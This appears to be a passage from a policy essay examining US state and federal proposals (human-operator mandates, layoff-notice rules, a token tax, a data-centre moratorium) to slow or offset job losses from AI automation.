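A bill on driverless trucks would have been much harder to evade. It would have required a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle of 10,000 pounds or more on public roads, so one person could not have supervised five trucks from an office. A haulier could have moved some goods into vans below the weight limit, but this would have needed more drivers. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2023, when the head of the state's labour federation estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in California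 (Fortune, 2023). He rejected a nearly identical bill the next year. The *AB 2286 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) states that his administration remained committed to working on traffic safety, worker protections and jobs.

In 2025 the governors of California and Colorado vetoed bills that would have required human drivers in commercial delivery vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* (2025). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also vetoed a bill to discourage automation of dock work in the state's ports.

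California has thus reserved teaching for people, though employers had hardly begun to replace teachers, and left driving open to machines. KALW's *New bill would halt AI from replacing Cal State professors* (2026) found few examples of Cal State trying to replace faculty with AI, although it had a $17 million contract with OpenAI. This fits Desmet and Parente's theory that workers can block a machine when firms have little to gain from it. Another possible explanation is that voters care more about who teaches their children than about who drives a lorry. If the theory is right, the laws that are easiest to pass will save the fewest jobs, at least at first. They may save more later, because a university that wants to automate teaching will have to get the law repealed.

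### Human review, notice and the right to keep a job

SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, covers software used to judge workers rather than to replace them. From July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The worker receives written notice and can ask for a description of the data behind the decision. Each violation can bring a $500 penalty, and a union can waive the law's protections in its contract, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

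The law could save the job of a driver whom a faulty program had marked as late, but not the jobs of an insurer's 200 claims handlers if the managers themselves decided that AI agents were cheaper. It is most likely to protect the jobs of the managers who must check the software's recommendations.

SB 951 does address replacement, but it only requires employers to disclose information. Employers in California already had to give 60 days' notice before a mass layoff. If AI or other automation is a substantial cause, they must now include details such as which job functions they will automate. The state will publish summaries. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed this law and SB 947 because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

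According to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), one earlier version of the bill would have given displaced workers at larger employers the right to bid first on other positions in the company, and another would have required employers to tell the state when they stopped hiring because of AI. Legislators removed both provisions. The reporting requirement would have covered the main kind of displacement visible so far, since employers have mostly hired fewer people rather than dismissed workers. The final law requires only a state report on AI and hiring by January 2028.

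New York's experience suggests that employers may not admit to using AI. In 2025 the state began asking on its layoff forms whether automation was a cause, and by October no employer had said that AI was. Nationwide, the recruiting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 17,000 job losses attributed to AI or automation in the first nine months of that year. Employers have reason to be vague, since a firm that adopts AI, loses a contract and cuts 80 staff in the same month can honestly cite several causes.

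Some bills would make dismissal slower or more expensive. MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* describes a Minnesota proposal under which workers replaced by AI would keep their wages for 90 days and have access to retraining. For someone earning $40 an hour, the wages would cost the employer about $20,600. A New Jersey bill would require 90 days' notice and give displaced workers another 26 weeks of unemployment benefits. The benefits would help them find suitable work, but unless employers paid for them, they would not make replacing people less profitable.

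The Chinese court ruling that Frey described goes further than California's laws. It bars an employer from dismissing a worker simply because his role has been automated, which can prevent layoffs directly. However, the employer can still pay the worker to leave, find another reason to dismiss him, or stop hiring and wait for people to leave. A firm that expects to automate a job may also avoid hiring people it could not later dismiss, so the ruling protects people who have jobs better than people who are looking for one.

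### What a token tax would add to the bill

Most taxes on AI don't require anyone to prove why a worker lost her job. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced in August 2026, would tax the developers and sellers of large models. A company would owe 2 per cent of the value of the tokens its models process or 3 per cent of its revenue from AI services, whichever is greater (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Casar told the New York Times that using both measures would stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token, according to an extract in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*.

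These rates apply while unemployment is 5 per cent or less, and they increase as unemployment rises above that level. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the bill measures unemployment using U-4, which includes people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none for them. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as childcare and house building, and humans would have to perform the main duties of those jobs.

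At the starting rates, the tax would hardly change an employer's decision. If a worker costs $w$ an hour and an agent that does the same work costs $c$, the tax rate at which the agent loses its price advantage is

$$t^{*} = \frac{w}{c}-1$$

If a worker costs $40 an hour and an AI agent costs $4, a tax on the agent would have to be 900 per cent to make their costs equal. A 3 per cent tax raises the agent's cost to $4.12, and the employer still saves almost $36 an hour.

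The tax affects the decision only when the two costs are close, and falling prices soon cancel it. If the price of an agent's work halves every $T$ years, a tax at rate $t$ delays the moment when the agent becomes cheaper than the worker by

$$\text{Delay} = T\log_2(1+t)$$

If the price halves every year, a 3 per cent tax delays replacement by about 16 days, and a 50 per cent tax by seven months.

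The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) argues that the tax would also save jobs by helping to cancel out the tax break companies get when they automate. The tax break exists because American employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on software. On a wage of $40 an hour, payroll tax is about $3, while the new tax on the $4 agent would be 12 cents. In this example, the new tax would need a rate of about 75 per cent to cancel out the tax break.

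### Raising money or slowing AI

Gordon and Patel raise the main objection in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*. A tax that sharply reduces AI use also reduces its own revenue, so one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. Casar's starting rates are clearly better suited to raising revenue than to slowing AI. They are also close to Costinot and Werning's estimate that the best tax on industrial robots is a few per cent at most.

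The revenue would also be modest compared with the harm. If agents replaced a million workers at $4 an hour, employers would spend $8 billion a year on the agents. A 3 per cent tax would raise $240 million, enough for 4,800 public jobs at $50,000 each. The government would also collect tax on AI that replaces nobody, so the programme could be larger. But the rate would rise only if unemployment did, and the displacement visible so far has hardly affected unemployment.

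Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, sees an advantage in tying the tax to AI's success. The tax will raise little if AI companies are wrong about replacing millions of people, and it will pay for a response if they are right. Casar makes a similar argument against economists who would rather tax corporate profits, which can rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

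Gordon and Patel point out that a token tax covers productive and wasteful uses alike. A hospital that uses AI to find tumours would pay the same rate as a bank that uses it to replace clerks. They prefer taxing capital income more effectively, since much of AI's gains will go to investors. The revenue could pay for help to displaced workers without making any particular use of AI more expensive, but this also means the tax would not give employers a reason to keep workers.

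Other legislators have proposed different taxes. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a draft from Senator Ron Wyden that would tax the gross receipts of American data centre operators and end their tax incentives. Representative Andrea Salinas proposed a charge on the electricity they use. Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would instead take a one-time 50% stake in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give the public shares in them. Mississippi legislators considered taxing larger employers for each position they displaced.

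The last column of this table uses invented figures for an agent's cost ($4) and electricity use (one kilowatt-hour) per hour of work.

| Proposal | What it taxes | Rate | Tax for each worker replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | AI tokens or revenue | 2 or 3 per cent at first | $240 a year |
| Salinas's bill | Electricity in data centres above 1 megawatt | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $20 a year |
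| Mississippi's HB 1810 | Positions displaced by AI | Up to $10,000 each | Up to $10,000 |
| Sanders's wealth fund | Three AI companies | 50 per cent, once | Nothing directly |

The employer in the example saves $72,000 a year on each worker it replaces, so even Mississippi's tax would not stop it from replacing them. The tax might protect a part-time job if replacing the worker saved only $8,000. But employers would have to report that AI had displaced someone, and New York's experience suggests that few would do so even when reporting costs them nothing. A new company that used agents from its first day would owe no tax, because it had never employed anyone to displace. Casar's bill has a similar weakness for open-weight models, since a company using one pays only if it does so to reduce workforce costs.

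New Jersey's bill would instead give employers a tax credit of up to $750,000 for keeping their headcount while they introduce AI. This avoids arguments about what caused each dismissal, but some of the money would go to growing firms that had not planned to cut staff.

In 2025 Sanders's staff proposed a robot tax on companies that use AI to expand automation. Reason's *Democrats Are Proposing a 'Robot Tax' To Save Jobs From AI* argues that foreign competitors would keep automating and sell cheaper products, so American firms would cut jobs anyway. It adds that protected workers would miss the chance to learn to use AI. These are serious objections to a tax large enough to keep AI agents out of offices, but a 3 per cent tax is probably too small to do such damage or to save many jobs.

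Where a government collects the tax also matters. Researchers at the Tax Foundation warn that Wyden's plan might push data-centre investment overseas. American employers could then replace staff with agents that run abroad. A tax on AI sold to American customers would avoid this if the government could also collect it from foreign sellers.

Some people in the industry accept the idea of a tax. Amodei has suggested that the government could take 3 per cent of revenue from the use of models and redistribute it, though he noted this was not in his economic interest. OpenAI has suggested that governments raise taxes on capital gains and corporate income, or explore new taxes related to automated labour, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. Anthropic and OpenAI could pay such taxes and still sell agents to employers.

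### A moratorium on data centres

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214, would limit the quantity of computing instead of raising its price. The bill, which Sanders drafted for the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres nationwide.

A data centre meets the definition if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", which the draft does not define. It also qualifies if it has a power capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts and equipment typical of AI, meaning either racks that can receive at least 20 kilowatts each or liquid cooling for individual components. Connected sites under the same control count as one, so a company could not avoid the power limit by splitting a data centre into smaller connected sites.

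The second test covers a 30-megawatt centre with liquid cooling, even if it only forecasts the weather, but not one that stores films on ordinary air-cooled racks. A 15-megawatt centre running office agents would fall below the power limit, but the moratorium would still apply if a court decided it ran AI at scale. Even a small centre can do a lot of work. If each agent uses one kilowatt, 20 megawatts can run 20,000 agents day and night, which matches the hours of about 88,000 full-time employees. Replacing a million people would take between 11 and 12 such centres.

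The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that expressly ended it and met a long list of conditions. The laws would have to require the government to approve AI products as safe and effective before release. They would also have to include policies "to prevent job displacement due to artificial intelligence" and ensure that the public shared in the wealth that AI companies create. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and the communities affected would have to be able to reject them.

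The bill thus ties protection from misuse to protection of jobs. If Congress agreed on strict safety reviews but not on displacement, construction would remain illegal. Supporters may see this as useful pressure on AI companies to accept both. But disagreement about jobs could delay the safety reviews, or Congress could end the moratorium with a vague promise about jobs. None of the three Californian laws that reserve work for people would clearly "prevent" displacement, and the laws on review and notice would fall far short.

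### What the existing centres could still do

Existing data centres would keep running, and they may already have enough capacity to replace many workers. Salinas expects her tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies that the centres it covers use 176 billion kilowatt-hours annually. Most of that electricity goes to other uses, such as storing files and running websites. If companies used a tenth of the total to run AI agents that each draw one kilowatt, the agents could work as many hours as 8.8 million full-time employees.

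The ban on upgrades would probably stop companies from replacing old chips with faster ones, but it would not stop programmers from making models more efficient. If the computing needed for an hour of an agent's work halved every year, the same chips could run eight times as many agents after three years. The moratorium would therefore slow displacement only if demand for agents grew faster than efficiency. It would have a stronger effect on companies that need new, larger data centres to train their next models, so it might also delay some new dangerous abilities.

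Companies could also build abroad. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that if America blocks data centres, the business will move overseas and take jobs and tax revenue with it. The bill's export clause is meant to prevent this. It would require the Commerce Department to ban exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage to any country without laws comparable to those the bill calls for, if the equipment is for AI data centres or for training or using AI at scale. The ban would also cover re-exports through a third country.

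The clause would make it harder to move a planned American data centre to a country with weaker rules. It would not remove chips already abroad or stop a foreign company from making its own. It would also affect countries that had no part in displacing American workers. A hospital group in a poorer country might be unable to buy equipment for AI diagnosis because its government had not passed a law to protect office workers.

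### Towns that voted against data centres

Voters in several states have begun to restrict data centres, most recently in local ballots in November 2026. These votes are weak evidence that people want to slow automation, because opponents usually object to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution. Some office workers may also fear for their jobs, but keeping a data centre out of their town does not protect those jobs, because employers can rent AI agents from a centre in another state. If enough towns refused, building data centres would become slower and more expensive everywhere. But a developer that paid for clean power and recycled its water could answer most of the objections and still rent out agents to replace clerks.
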